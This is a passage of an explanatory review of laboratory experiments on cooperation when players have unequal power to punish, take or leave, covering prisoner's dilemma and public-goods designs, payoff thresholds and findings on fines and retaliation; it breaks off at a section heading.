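# Cooperation when players hold unequal power to punish or leave: the experimental evidence

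## What counts as unequal power in these games, and what does theory predict?

Experiments on cooperation usually have strangers play on computers for small sums. Each player earns most by cheating, but the group earns most if nobody cheats. Many experimenters also let players respond to a cheat, either by paying to reduce the cheat's earnings or by leaving. In most of these experiments, every player has the same power to respond. Power is seldom so equal in ordinary life. For example, a firm can usually replace a worker more easily than the worker can replace the job, and people have begun to deal with AI agents that may be much weaker or stronger than they are. Some experimenters therefore give players unequal power to see whether cooperation survives and who ends up with the gains.

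### The games

The simplest of the games is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1950, two researchers, Flood and Dresher, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners and their sentences to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry recounts.

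Every calculation below uses the payoffs from *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), an experiment on unequal punishment. Each cell gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| You defect | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The numbers amount to this: cooperating costs you 2 and gives the other player 3.

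A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repetition can provide one, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. This future loss matters more when the continuation probability, δ, the chance of another round, is higher, just as it would if the players were more patient. If both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect for good, cooperation earns 1 a round over an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds, while defection earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 2/3, which corresponds to at least three expected rounds.

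A public-goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member keeps money or pays it into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among everyone, contributors or not. In either game, the experimenter can add costly punishment, which lets players pay a fee to fine someone after seeing what the others did. At a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:4, the punisher pays 1 to take away 4, and nobody receives the money.

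### What happens when everyone has the same power

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) is the standard demonstration that punishment increases cooperation. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens. Every token put in the pot paid 0.4 to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained overall. All 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups each round, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. When the groups stayed together, the averages were 7.5 and 17.0. In the last round, 82.5% of people in stable groups contributed all 20 tokens when they could punish each other, while 53% contributed nothing when they could not.

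After this, it is hard to doubt that the option to punish raises contributions, but the reason is less clear. The review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* warns that many analyses, including Fehr and Gächter's, leave open whether people give more because they were fined or because they are matching the rest of the group.

Punishment can raise cooperation without raising average earnings, because every fine takes money from both players. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. Each unit a player spent on punishment took four from the partner. With punishment available, cooperation rose from 21.2% to 52.4% of decisions in one version of the game, and from 43.0% to 59.7% in a version where cooperation benefited the partner more. Average earnings did not change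 significantly in either version. The players who punished most tended to earn least, and the highest earners mostly responded to defection by defecting. Punishing was expensive in this design because a player who punished could not also cooperate or defect in that round.

Whether punishment raises earnings depends on the design of the game. *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, a National Geographic article on work by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, reports that both groups and individuals end up better off with punishment when the game is longer. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that harsher fines raised both contributions and net earnings when players could see exactly what the others had done. When players could not, access to ordinary punishment lowered earnings, and very severe punishment only restored earnings to about the level expected without punishment.

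Even when players have equal power, the effect of punishment on group earnings seems to depend on the setting. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest single experiments to date, which varied 14 features of the game at once across 360 conditions and 7,100 people. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. Efficiency measures group earnings on a scale from 0, when nobody contributes, to 1, when everyone does. A second, more precise wave showed a smaller average drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which is only just consistent with chance. In that wave, the effect ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain across settings, and the best predictor was whether players could talk to each other. Since punishment can raise contributions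 without raising earnings even when power is equal, an experiment in which unequal punishers cooperate a lot but earn no more than they would have without punishment does not by itself show that inequality does harm.

### Four kinds of power

Psychologists define power broadly as unequal control over what someone else gets. Experimenters have built it into these games in four main ways.

A strong player may **punish harder for the same fee**. For example, each player pays 1 to punish, but one takes away 4 and the other takes away only 1. Or one player may be **the only one who can punish**, so the others can't fine a cheat or retaliate when fined. A player may also be able to **take** a share of what another has earned. Or a player may **lose less by leaving** because they have a better outside option, which is whatever a player gets after leaving or refusing to play.

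Punishing, taking and leaving differ enough that results from one may not apply to the others. Punishment needs explaining because the punisher gives up earnings and gets nothing back directly, whereas taking benefits the taker directly. A player who leaves may harm the partner unintentionally, by ending an interaction the partner needed more. The power to harm also need not serve cooperation. Bone and colleagues distinguish punishment, which typically aims at mutual cooperation, from coercion, in which the target would do better to avoid the aggressor but cannot.

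### What a fine can do on paper

In this example, the players face the payoffs in the table, and after each round either can pay 1 to fine the other. The fine is 4 when the strong player imposes it and 1 when the weak player does.

A weak player who defects on a cooperating partner and is fined earns 3 − 4 = −1, compared with 1 for cooperating, so the fine removes the temptation to defect within a single round. A strong player who defects on a weak one and is fined earns 3 − 1 = 2, which is still more than 1. The weak player therefore cannot deter defection with fines and has to rely on the threat of refusing to cooperate afterwards, which works only if δ is high enough.

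The weak fine helps a little, lowering the threshold for δ from 2/3 to 1/2. A strong player who expects a fine of 1 and then permanent mutual defection gets 2 in total from defecting, so cooperation is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.

These calculations assume that players will impose the fine, but they may not, because the defection has already happened by the time they decide and the fee would only add to their losses. Fehr and Gächter explain that if players care only about money, nobody will pay to punish in the last round, so nobody will fear punishment and nobody will contribute. Everyone can foresee this one round earlier, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The threat to stop cooperating is credible, however, because defecting is the best reply to a player who is defecting. In the terms of Manea's lecture slides, *Repeated Games* (2016), the prisoner's dilemma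 already has an equilibrium that holds each player to the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Other punishments may also hurt the punishers, who then need a reason to carry them out.

Anger is one such reason, and Fehr and Gächter think it explains much of what they saw. Another is that in a repeated game the punisher can recover the fee. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, derives the condition for this. Suppose punishing costs a fee p and imposes a fine q, and each act of cooperation has a net cost c and gives every other member b. A defector who responds to fines will add about q/c acts of cooperation, each worth b to the punisher, so punishing is profitable when qb/c > p. In a group of three that doubles its contributions, a unit spent on punishing returns 6 if it fines the target 3 units, and 2 if it fines the target 1. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that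 defectors respond and that enough rounds remain for them to do so.

For the pair in the table, suppose one fine would restore cooperation for good, and without it both players would defect from then on. The punisher pays 1 now and gains 1 in every later round. Those gains are worth δ/(1 − δ), which covers the fee if δ ≥ 1/2. The weak and strong players pay the same fee, so on cost alone their threats are equally credible. But their fines affect the other player differently, and so differ in how likely they are to make that player cooperate again.

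Strong and weak players also differ in how much they risk from retaliation. People fine those who fined them, and this can undo the whole benefit of punishment. When the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish their punishers in a game based on Fehr and Gächter's, contributions fell about as fast as they did with no punishment. With unequal fines, a strong player who punishes could lose 2 (the fee and a possible fine of 1) to take away 4, while a weak player could lose 5 to take away 1.

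### What an outside option does

A good outside option changes the incentives of the player who holds it. *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* (Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda, 2009) models a pair in which one player can quit after any round and collect a fixed sum in every round afterwards. The partner cannot quit and gets nothing once the other has left. A worker who can find another job, or a customer who can find another shop, is in roughly the first player's position.

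Call the outside sum w, and let it lie between 0 and 1, so that leaving beats mutual defection but not mutual cooperation. The player who can leave may cheat once, pocket 3, and go. Cooperation holds only if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δw/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (3 − 1)/(3 − w).

At w = 0 the mobile partner needs a δ of at least 2/3 to cooperate, the same as in the ordinary repeated game. The threshold is 0.8 at w = 0.5 and above 0.95 at w = 0.9, and as w approaches 1 no amount of patience is enough. The partner who cannot leave still needs only 2/3, so cooperation fails first for the partner with the better outside option. At δ = 0.75 and w = 0.5, the stuck partner would be willing to keep cooperating but the mobile one would not. The stuck partner can foresee this, so steady cooperation never starts.

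The mobile player also loses from this. At those values, lasting cooperation would be worth 4 in total, while defecting alongside a wary partner and then leaving is worth 1.5. An option to leave can hurt the player who has it, because it prevents them from credibly promising to stay.

In real relationships nobody knows exactly what the next outside offer will be, and Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda show that this uncertainty can sustain cooperation. In their example, the payoffs are 7 for cooperation, 9 for cheating and 1 for mutual defection, and the outside option gives 6 a round. At δ = 0.6, cheating and leaving is worth 18, while cooperation is worth only 17.5. If the outside option is instead either 7.5 or 4.5, with equal odds each round, its average is still 6, but cooperating until the 7.5 offer arrives is worth slightly more than 18. The player therefore cooperates, but only until that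 offer arrives.

Outside options can also help people cooperate. In *Cooperation When Surrounded by Exploiters*, Moav, Pascali and Pauzner model patient people who meet partners at random in a population full of impatient cheats and cannot tell who is who. If everyone must play, even the patient people fail to cooperate. If people can stay out, cooperation becomes possible no matter how few of them are patient. This result is about who enters a relationship, while the threshold above is about how people behave once they are in one.

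### How far one player can push another

Game theorists measure this with the minmax payoff, which lecture notes from Ohio State University define as the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone. A player who responds as well as possible gets at least this much.

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, both players have a floor of 0, because the worst the other can do is defect, and defecting in return gives 0 rather than the −2 from cooperating. Unequal fines give the players different floors. A strong player who defects and fines in every round can hold the weak one to −4, while the weak player can hold the strong one only to −1 by doing the same. An outside option raises its owner's floor, because that player can always defect once and then leave. At w = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, this secures a total of 2, while a partner without this option can secure 0.

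The floors matter because of the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs that leaves each of them above the floor. Suppose the weak player always cooperates and the strong player always defects, so that the weak player gets −2 a round and the strong player gets 3. In the plain game this cannot last, because the weak player would rather defect and get 0. It still cannot last if both players can fine only 1, because the floors are then −1. But if the strong player can fine 4, the weak player's floor is −4. Since −2 is above that floor, a patient strong player could in principle sustain the arrangement indefinitely.

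Two strong players could in theory sustain the same lopsided arrangement in either direction. With unequal fines, only one direction is possible, because the strong player's floor of −1 rules out the reverse. The arrangement is then coercion in Bone and colleagues' sense, since the weak player would be better off never playing. Letting the weak player sit out a round for 0 would raise that player's floor back to 0 and end the arrangement, which is why Bone and colleagues let their players sit rounds out.

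Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 1, is also above both floors, as are many arrangements in between. The theorem shows which arrangements can last, but not which of them people will settle into.

### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that inequality makes cooperation more stable because weak players are afraid to retaliate. Between equals, a fine can provoke a fine in return, and Dreber and colleagues saw some pairs ruin each other's earnings this way. A weak player who has just lost 4 to a fine has good reason not to respond. Bone and colleagues cite male cleaner fish, which are larger than females and punish them for cheating while the two feed from the same client. The females never punish back. The team expected weak players to cooperate more when facing a strong partner, especially after a fine, and to punish and retaliate less. If so, strong players lose less by punishing,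 and their punishment is more effective.

The argument gives the weak player a reason to cooperate but does little to explain why the strong player should. Dreber and colleagues themselves suspected that costly punishment might have evolved to force submission and establish dominance, which is different from getting both sides to cooperate.

The opposite prediction is that inequality undermines reciprocity, the habit of returning cooperation for cooperation. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, make the case with an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Cooperating costs c and ordinarily gives the partner b. A strong player's cooperation gives (1 + α)b and a weak player's gives (1 − α)b, where α measures the inequality. The total that two cooperators produce stays the same,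 but the strong player receives the smaller share, having only a weak partner to receive it from. Players follow one of two strategies, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) or constant defection, and nobody ever makes a mistake. Cooperation between unequals is then stable only if

δ > c/((1 − α)b).

The payoffs in the table fit this model, with b = 3 and c = 2. The threshold is 2/3 at α = 0 and 0.83 at α = 0.2. From α = 1/3 upwards, no continuation probability is high enough, because the strong player's share no longer exceeds the cost of cooperating. The weak player gains more from the partnership than in the equal game and would cooperate at lower values of δ, so the strong player defects first. Constant defection by both players is also stable at every level of inequality, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed even when α is below 1/3.

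In another version, players are sometimes strong and sometimes weak, and can adjust their behavior to their position. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategies that ignore power win except in a narrow range of conditions. But the result differs in the snowdrift game, where doing a job alone is better than leaving it undone. When relationships are short, the strategy that spreads is to cooperate with equals and superiors and defect against inferiors. Cooperation still declines as inequality grows.

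Some evidence from people supports Colnaghi and colleagues. In older experiments, cooperation was lower with unequal payoffs than with equal ones, and the players who had less to gain from it were more tempted to defect. But power in their model is power to benefit someone, and nobody can fine, seize or leave. Of the four kinds of power, the outside option is the most similar, because it also leaves one side with less to lose when the relationship breaks down. The two thresholds rise for that reason. A harsher fine leaves the strong player's gain from mutual cooperation at 1 a round, but adds the possibility of getting 3 a round from a partner too frightened to object. The two predictions can therefore both be right, since they concern different sorts of power, and both would apply to an employer who can punish and replace a worker.

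## Does cooperation suffer when some players can punish harder than others?

Unequal power to punish does not reduce cooperation on average, at least among the students who take part in most of these experiments. Pairs with one strong and one weak player cooperate about as often as pairs of equals, and the same holds for groups in which one member's fines hurt more than the others'. The reason is less clear. In pairs, fines seem to have very little effect, and in the main group experiment nobody learned who had fined them, so weak players could not retaliate.

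### Pairs in which one player's fines hurt more

Bone and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people at University College London to be strong or weak players. For each unit they paid to punish a partner, strong players took away four units and weak players took away one. Everyone played one game against a partner of their own type and one against a partner of the other type, in varying order. Each game lasted 50 rounds, but the players knew only that it would last between 20 and 100.

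In each round both players chose to cooperate, defect or sit out. If neither sat out, each then saw what the other had done and could impose a fine. The instructions avoided loaded words, calling players "type 1" or "type 2" rather than strong or weak. A unit was worth 6 pence, so a strong player's fine was worth 24 pence.

| | Weak, facing weak | Weak, facing strong | Strong, facing strong | Strong, facing weak |
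|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Fined a defector after cooperating | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |
| Fined a defector after also defecting | 7% | 11% | 23% | 27% |
| Fined a cooperator | 3% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Sat the round out | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| Retaliated | 0% | 21% | 24% | 0% |

The two members of unequal pairs cooperated 77% and 78% of the time. The midpoint between weak pairs and strong pairs is also 77%, so inequality itself made no visible difference to average cooperation. The partner's strength did make a difference. Weak players cooperated 7 points more against a strong partner than against a weak one, and strong players 6 points more.

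Strong players cooperated just as often as the weak players they faced, so these averages also give no sign that they exploited their partners. Weak players sat out 19% of rounds against strong partners, and both types were more likely to sit out after a fine. The cooperation rates exclude the rounds that were sat out, but this does not distort the comparison much. Adding the two players' rates of sitting out gives an upper limit on the share of rounds excluded, which is 23% for unequal pairs, 24% for weak pairs and 16% for strong pairs.

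Bone and colleagues analyzed behavior rather than earnings, on the grounds that laboratory earnings depend on payoffs the experimenter has picked more or less arbitrarily. That is reasonable for studying how people respond to fines, but it means the experiment does not show which type of player earned more.

### Did the fines work?

Strong players fined weak players often enough to make defecting against them less profitable than cooperating. A weak player who defected against a cooperating strong partner earned 3 but had a 59% chance of then losing 4, for an average of 0.64, compared with 1 for cooperating. In every other pairing, defecting against a cooperator earned more than cooperating in the short run, with an average of 1.44 between two strong players, 2.69 for a strong player facing a weak one, and 2.75 between two weak players.

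However, strong players also fined 9% of the weak partners who had cooperated. Those fines cost a cooperator 0.36 on average, and 1 minus 0.36 is again 0.64. The 9% includes rounds in which the strong player had defected, so the risk of a fine after both players cooperated may have been smaller. Still, fining cooperators removed a fair part of the weak player's incentive to cooperate.

Bone and colleagues then looked at what defectors did in the next round. Weak players who had defected on a cooperator switched to cooperation 43% of the time if they were not fined and 35% of the time if they were, which is not a meaningful difference. Fines from weak players also made little difference to strong defectors, who switched 59% of the time without a fine and 61% of the time with one. Fines seem to have backfired between two strong players, where 71% of defectors switched to cooperation when they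 were not fined, but only 22% did so after a fine. Fines from a partner who had also defected had no meaningful effect on anyone.

The partner's cooperation was a much better predictor. Defectors switched to cooperating 48% of the time if the partner had just cooperated and 10% of the time if the partner had defected. This fits what Dreber and colleagues saw among the highest earners in pairs of equally powerful players.

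These next-round comparisons may make fines look more harmful than they were, because players chose whom to fine. Someone might forgive a reliable partner's single lapse but fine a partner who cheats all the time. The gap between 71% and 22% would then partly reflect differences between those relationships. The statistical models account for some people being more cooperative than others, but not for each pair's whole history.

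The comparison between strong and weak partners is sounder because the experimenters assigned the types and everyone met both. It suggests that a strong partner's power to fine may encourage cooperation even if the fines themselves do not. Bone and colleagues missed this at first, but argued in a follow-up paper that the threat may be enough. Another possible explanation is that weak players were returning their partners' cooperation, since strong partners cooperated with them 78% of the time and weak partners 70%.

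### Who hits back?

Weak players retaliated against strong partners in 21% of cases, contrary to the prediction that they would not dare to. Strong players retaliated against strong partners in 24% of cases, and no player of either type retaliated against a weak partner.

One possible reason is that a strong player's fine looks self-serving. It costs the punisher 1 and the target 4, so the punisher gains 3 relative to the target. A weak player's fine costs both players 1 and leaves the gap unchanged. Bone and colleagues suggest that people may see the strong player's fine as an attempt to win rather than a complaint about cheating, and resent it. This would also explain why fines between strong players were followed by so much defection.

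But this conclusion rests on very few events. Bone and colleagues counted an act as retaliation only if a player defected, was fined for it, and in the next round fined a partner who had cooperated. That sequence could have occurred only 107 times in the experiment. The published standard errors imply that roughly 80 of those chances arose against strong punishers and perhaps two dozen against weak ones. Several of them may also have involved the same people. A rate of zero in such a small sample is compatible with a true rate well above zero.

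The narrow definition also excludes most of what a resentful player might do, including defecting in return, fining a partner who has since defected, and sitting out. Weak players sat out more often than anyone else, and for them it was the cheaper response because it carried no fee and ended the round before the strong player could fine them again.

### When cooperation can be partial

Bone and colleagues saw a flaw in their first design. If players can only cooperate or defect, and many defectors switch to cooperating just because their partner cooperates, punishment can do little to increase cooperation because those players are already cooperating fully.

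In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) therefore let 120 new players choose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. The interaction lasted for the shorter of the two chosen times. Each player earned 1 unit per second, and whoever chose the shorter time got a bonus of 6 units. If both chose the same time, they split the bonus. Two players who both chose five seconds got 8 units each, but if one chose four instead, that player got 10 and the partner got 4.

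Stopping one second before the partner always earned 2 more than matching them. The strong player's fine was now 6, enough to cancel the bonus, while the weak player's was still 1. Players learned whether their partner had chosen more, less or the same, but not the exact figure.

Cooperation followed much the same pattern as before. The median player chose 2.51 seconds in weak pairs and 3.85 in strong pairs. In unequal pairs, the median was 3.32 for the weak player and 3.24 for the strong one. Again, unequal pairs fell in between, and both types cooperated more with a strong partner.

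Fines again had no detectable effect on what the target did next, whether the target was weak or strong and whether the pair was equal or unequal. Strong players fined 41% of the weak partners who had undercut them, so undercutting by a second cost a weak player 2.46 on average, slightly more than the 2 it gained. Yet weak players who were fined for undercutting were no more likely to raise their cooperation than those who were not fined.

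In the first experiment, a player who wanted to avoid another fine could sit out instead of cooperating, and Bone and colleagues thought punishment might work better without that option. In the second, playing nearly always paid something, and players sat out only about 3% of rounds, compared with 11% in the first. Fines still worked no better, which suggests that sitting out wasn't the main reason they failed.

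The first experiment's odd result about retaliation did not appear in the second. Both types of player retaliated, and neither the player's own strength nor the pairing made a clear difference. Weak players punished strong partners slightly less often than weak ones (14% against 19% of the times a partner undercut them), as the theory predicts, although in the first experiment they had punished strong partners more. The safest conclusion from the two experiments is that being weak does not reliably stop people from retaliating. The claim that people retaliate only against the strong rests on a few cases in the first experiment.

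The fines may have failed for several reasons. A cheat who paid the strong player's fine still finished the round ahead of the partner. In the second game, someone who chose four seconds against five ended with 4 after the fine, while the punisher ended with 3. A player who cares about beating the partner therefore has no reason to stop. The stakes were also small: a strong player's fine took 12 pence, whereas a female cleaner fish that provokes a larger male may risk her life. Finally, the fines were fixed, so nobody could start with a small one and escalate. Bone and colleagues consider escalation the obvious next thing to test.

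### One strong player in a group of four

Fines might matter more in groups than in pairs. A player can respond to a cheat by refusing to cooperate, which hurts only the cheat in a pair but also hurts everyone who has been contributing in a group.

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, ran what they believed to be the first experiment with unequal punishers. Participants played a public-goods game with punishment in groups of four. In some groups, all members had equally effective punishment. In others, one strong member's fines took away more per unit spent than those of each of the three weak members. The experiment included two versions of the equal game, which differed in how effective punishment was, and four of the unequal game, which differed in the size of the gap between strong and weak members.

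The experimenters compared equal and unequal groups with the same average punishment effectiveness, which isolates the effect of spreading power unevenly. Otherwise, making one person stronger would also raise the group's total punishing power, and more effective punishment tends to raise contributions on its own.

Nikiforakis and his co-authors saw reasons why unequal power to punish might help cooperation and reasons why it might hurt. A strong member might discipline a cheat alone, where equals would have to act together. Punishment benefits the whole group, but each member would rather leave it to someone else, and a single strong member is an obvious person to do it. But the strong member also has less to fear from the others and may stop contributing, and people who contribute only if others do may then stop too. The group also comes to depend on one person, who may not want to punish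 anyone.

The last worry is serious because so many people never punish. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, used six economic games to sort 2,010 people in Britain and the United States by how they punished, and the most common strategy was never to punish. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all people never punish. A random group of four would have no punisher only one time in sixteen, but a randomly chosen strong member would be a non-punisher half the time.

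On average, unequal power to punish does not seem to have affected cooperation. Nikiforakis and colleagues found that unequal groups sustained cooperation as well as equal groups with the same average punishment effectiveness, and were just as efficient. Strong members contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more, and still earned more. These averages do not rule out that unequal groups varied more, with some doing well because a strong member was willing to punish and others doing badly because a strong member was not. But strong members who failed to punish cannot have been common or harmful enough to lower the average.

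A strong member who contributes as much as the others and spends more on punishing can still end up richer. Everyone draws the same amount from the pot, so the difference has to come from the fines. The strong member faces only weak punishers, while each weak member faces two weak punishers and a strong one. Suppose a strong fine takes away 5, a weak fine takes away 1, and every member fines each of the others once. All four pay the same fees for punishing, but the strong member loses 3 to fines and each weak member loses 7. The strong member can use part of that difference to punish more often and still have more left than the others.

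Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace's 2007 draft reported that strong members contributed less than weak ones, but their 2009 working paper and the published article reported similar contributions from the two types. The abstracts do not explain the change. Both the draft and the article report that strong members punished more and that equal and unequal groups did about equally well overall, so those results look firmer than the one about contributions. If strong members do contribute somewhat less, that would be a further reason for their higher earnings.

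The most important limitation of this experiment is that players did not learn who had fined them, which made retaliation impossible, as Bone and colleagues point out. Retaliation undid the benefit of punishment in Nikiforakis's earlier experiment with equals, and a game without it cannot test whether strong punishers would fare better. The experiment does show that unequal power to punish does not damage cooperation when punishment is anonymous.

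The analysis also did not test whether a fine worked better when it came from a strong member. People who had contributed little gave more after being fined, which did not happen in the pairs, but low contributors in groups of equals do the same.

### When one member can punish more cheaply

Experimenters can also strengthen a player by lowering the fee that player pays to punish, without changing the fine. The sociologists Wojtek Przepiorka and Andreas Diekmann have used this approach to study who punishes when one punisher is enough. They use the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's sacrifice benefits everyone, but each player would prefer that someone else made it. A noisy passenger on a train creates this dilemma, because one complaint would quiet the carriage for everyone.

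In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), 252 students in Zurich played a stealing game. One player could take 50 units from each of two or five others. If at least one victim then paid to punish, all the victims got their money back. In equal groups, punishing cost any victim 25 units. In unequal groups, it cost one strong victim 25 and the others 35. The experimenters reshuffled groups and roles every round.

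Among equals, the theory predicts that more bystanders will make each one less likely to act. A victim who punishes is sure of 50 − 25 = 25. A victim who waits gets 50 if any of the others acts and nothing if none does. With n victims who each punish with probability p, the two options are equally good when

25 = 50 × [1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)],

which gives p = 1 − (1/2)^(1/(n − 1)). That comes to 50% with two victims and 16% with five. The chance that anyone acts at all falls from 75% to 58%.

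One simple equilibrium in an unequal group is for the strong victim always to punish and the others never to. In another, each victim punishes with some probability, and the strong victim does so less often than the weak one. With two victims, the strong one would punish 30% of the time and the weak one 50%, because each has to punish just often enough that the other earns the same whether or not they punish. This second equilibrium is not stable if players gradually adopt whatever earns more.

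In unequal groups, the students found the simple solution of leaving punishment to the strong victim. Before any extra penalty for thieves was introduced, the strong victim punished 88% of the time in groups with two victims and 73% in groups with five, while weak victims almost never punished. Victims in equal groups punished 47% and 24% of the time, respectively. With five victims, the strong one took a while to assume the role, but in the last five of these 15 rounds, strong victims punished 90% of the time in groups with two victims and 84% in groups with five, compared with 52% and 23% for victims in equal groups. Przepiorka and Diekmann had not predicted this learning effect and describe the analysis as exploratory. At both group sizes, thieves were punished more often in unequal groups, and it was more common for only one victim to pay for the punishment.

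In the second half of the game, a punished thief lost a further 60. Thefts fell in every condition. In groups with five victims, they fell more when the victims were unequal, but in groups with two victims the difference was not clear.

A small, arbitrary difference can help a group by settling who should act. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) had argued from an earlier experiment that such differences could lead to centralized enforcement, and that people don't need a preference for punishing to start it.

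However, this game is a favorable setting for that conclusion. Punishing is profitable for the strong victim, who pays 25 to recover 50, so there is no need to explain why anyone would punish at a loss. One punisher is also enough, and Przepiorka and Diekmann warn that the mechanism may work only in step-like games such as this one. In ordinary public-goods games, where every extra token helps a little, other experimenters have found that arbitrary differences between members can make cooperation worse.

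The strong player's position is also quite different from the one in Nikiforakis and colleagues' groups. After a theft, the strong victim ends up 25 worse off while the weak victims get everything back without paying, so being strong is a burden. Because the role passed to someone new each round, nobody carried that burden for long or had much reason to resent it. The thief also could not take revenge. A permanent enforcer who had to face the same thief again might be less willing to punish.

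### When members gain different amounts

In all the experiments so far, strong and weak players had the same stake in cooperation. Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl studied the reverse case, in which everyone can punish equally hard but some gain more from what the group produces. Their work shows what fines do when people disagree about how much each person should contribute.

Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, put 81 people in Amsterdam into groups of three for ten rounds. Each member had 20 tokens a round to keep or put in a shared pot. In normal groups, each token in the pot paid 0.5 to every member, so members lost money on each token they contributed. In privileged groups, one member got 1.5 per token and so made money by contributing, whatever the others did. In half of the treatments, members could also fine each other, at a cost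 to the punisher of one third of the fine.

Privileged groups had more to gain from cooperation. Each token a low-benefit member contributed cost that member 0.5 and gave the other two a combined 2, compared with 1 in a normal group. Without punishment, privileged groups contributed more, 26.0 of a possible 60 tokens against 12.6 in normal groups. With punishment, contributions rose to 37.1 in privileged groups and 47.2 in normal groups. With so few groups, this gap could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between low-benefit members, who contributed 15.7 tokens each in normal groups and 9.3 in privileged ones.

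Members of the two kinds of group lost similar amounts to punishment, so a lack of fines does not explain the shortfall. The problem was whom members fined and how those fined responded. High-benefit members punished the others with little regard for how much each had given, although they punished less when everyone gave everything. Low-benefit members fined the high-benefit member more than the contributions could explain, especially in the early rounds, apparently for being in the better position. When a low-benefit member who had given nothing was fined, they raised their contribution by only about half as much as a fined non-contributor in a normal group.

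Reuben and Riedl think that low-benefit members did not believe they deserved the fines. They may have seen the high-benefit member's contributions as self-interested and so felt no gratitude, and giving more in return would have made a richer person even richer. Members who saw it this way would consider a fine unjust rather than take it as a reminder to contribute.

Besides fining the others, high-benefit members could punish them by withholding contributions, and some did. Each token withheld reduced their own earnings by 0.5 and those of each other member by 0.5. When fines were not available, high-benefit members gave 17.0 tokens on average, although giving 20 would have earned them the most, and they gave less after the others had given less. When fines were available, their contributions were no longer related to the others'.

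Punishment barely changed average earnings in privileged groups, which were 33.0 tokens a round without it and 33.6 with it, but it shifted earnings toward the high-benefit member. That member's earnings rose from 42.0 to 52.4, while those of the low-benefit members fell from 28.5 to 24.2. Low-benefit members then earned about as much as people in normal groups with punishment, so they no longer gained from having a privileged partner. Because the fines were equal, this result shows that equal power to punish can still shift the gains toward one member if that member profits most from the cooperation that fines enforce.

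Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, first asked 225 students who were not playing what each member of a group ought to contribute. The students largely agreed that members of equal groups should all give the same high amount, but they disagreed about unequal groups. Some favored equal amounts and others favored amounts in proportion to what members had or gained, and their answers depended on the type of inequality.

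Other students then played the game. Without punishment, contributions fell toward zero in every type of group, whatever the onlookers thought was fair. With punishment, many groups of each type reached full contribution, and the rest settled on rules of their own. Where one member had twice as much money as the others and could contribute all of it, contributions were proportional to wealth. Members gave similar amounts where a cap stopped the richer member from giving more than the others could, and where one member got 0.75 per token and the others 0.5.

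Unequal groups can still enforce a standard. Members with unequal wealth mostly agreed on which standard to enforce, even where it left some better off than others, but members with unequal benefits tended to enforce whichever rule suited them. These groups may have differed from the privileged groups because a return of 0.75 still made contributing a sacrifice for the high-benefit member, so the others could see it as generous.

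This may help to explain why unequal fines did so little harm in Nikiforakis and colleagues' groups. Being strong changed only the fines a player could impose. Strong punishers paid the same as everyone else to put a token in the pot and got the same back, so equal contributions remained the obvious standard.

Neither of the two group designs with unequal punishment tests what happens when members both disagree and can take revenge. Nor do Reuben and Riedl's privileged groups, because members learned only how many punishment points they had received in total, not who had sent them. The nearest evidence comes from Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, who in 2012 let members of groups with unequal benefits punish their punishers. According to Reuben and Riedl's summary, those groups earned less than groups of equals because more fines provoked fines in return, and the experimenters attributed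 this to conflicting ideas of what each member should have contributed.

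## What do people do when they alone can punish?

In the group experiment with one strong punisher, the weak members could still fine the strong one. When only one person can punish, nobody can fine that person for cheating, so they can keep their own money while making the others contribute. Most people whom experimenters gave this role for a whole session got the others to contribute, but contributed less than they demanded from them. Results look better when the group picks the punisher and can take the power back.

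### A permanent punisher

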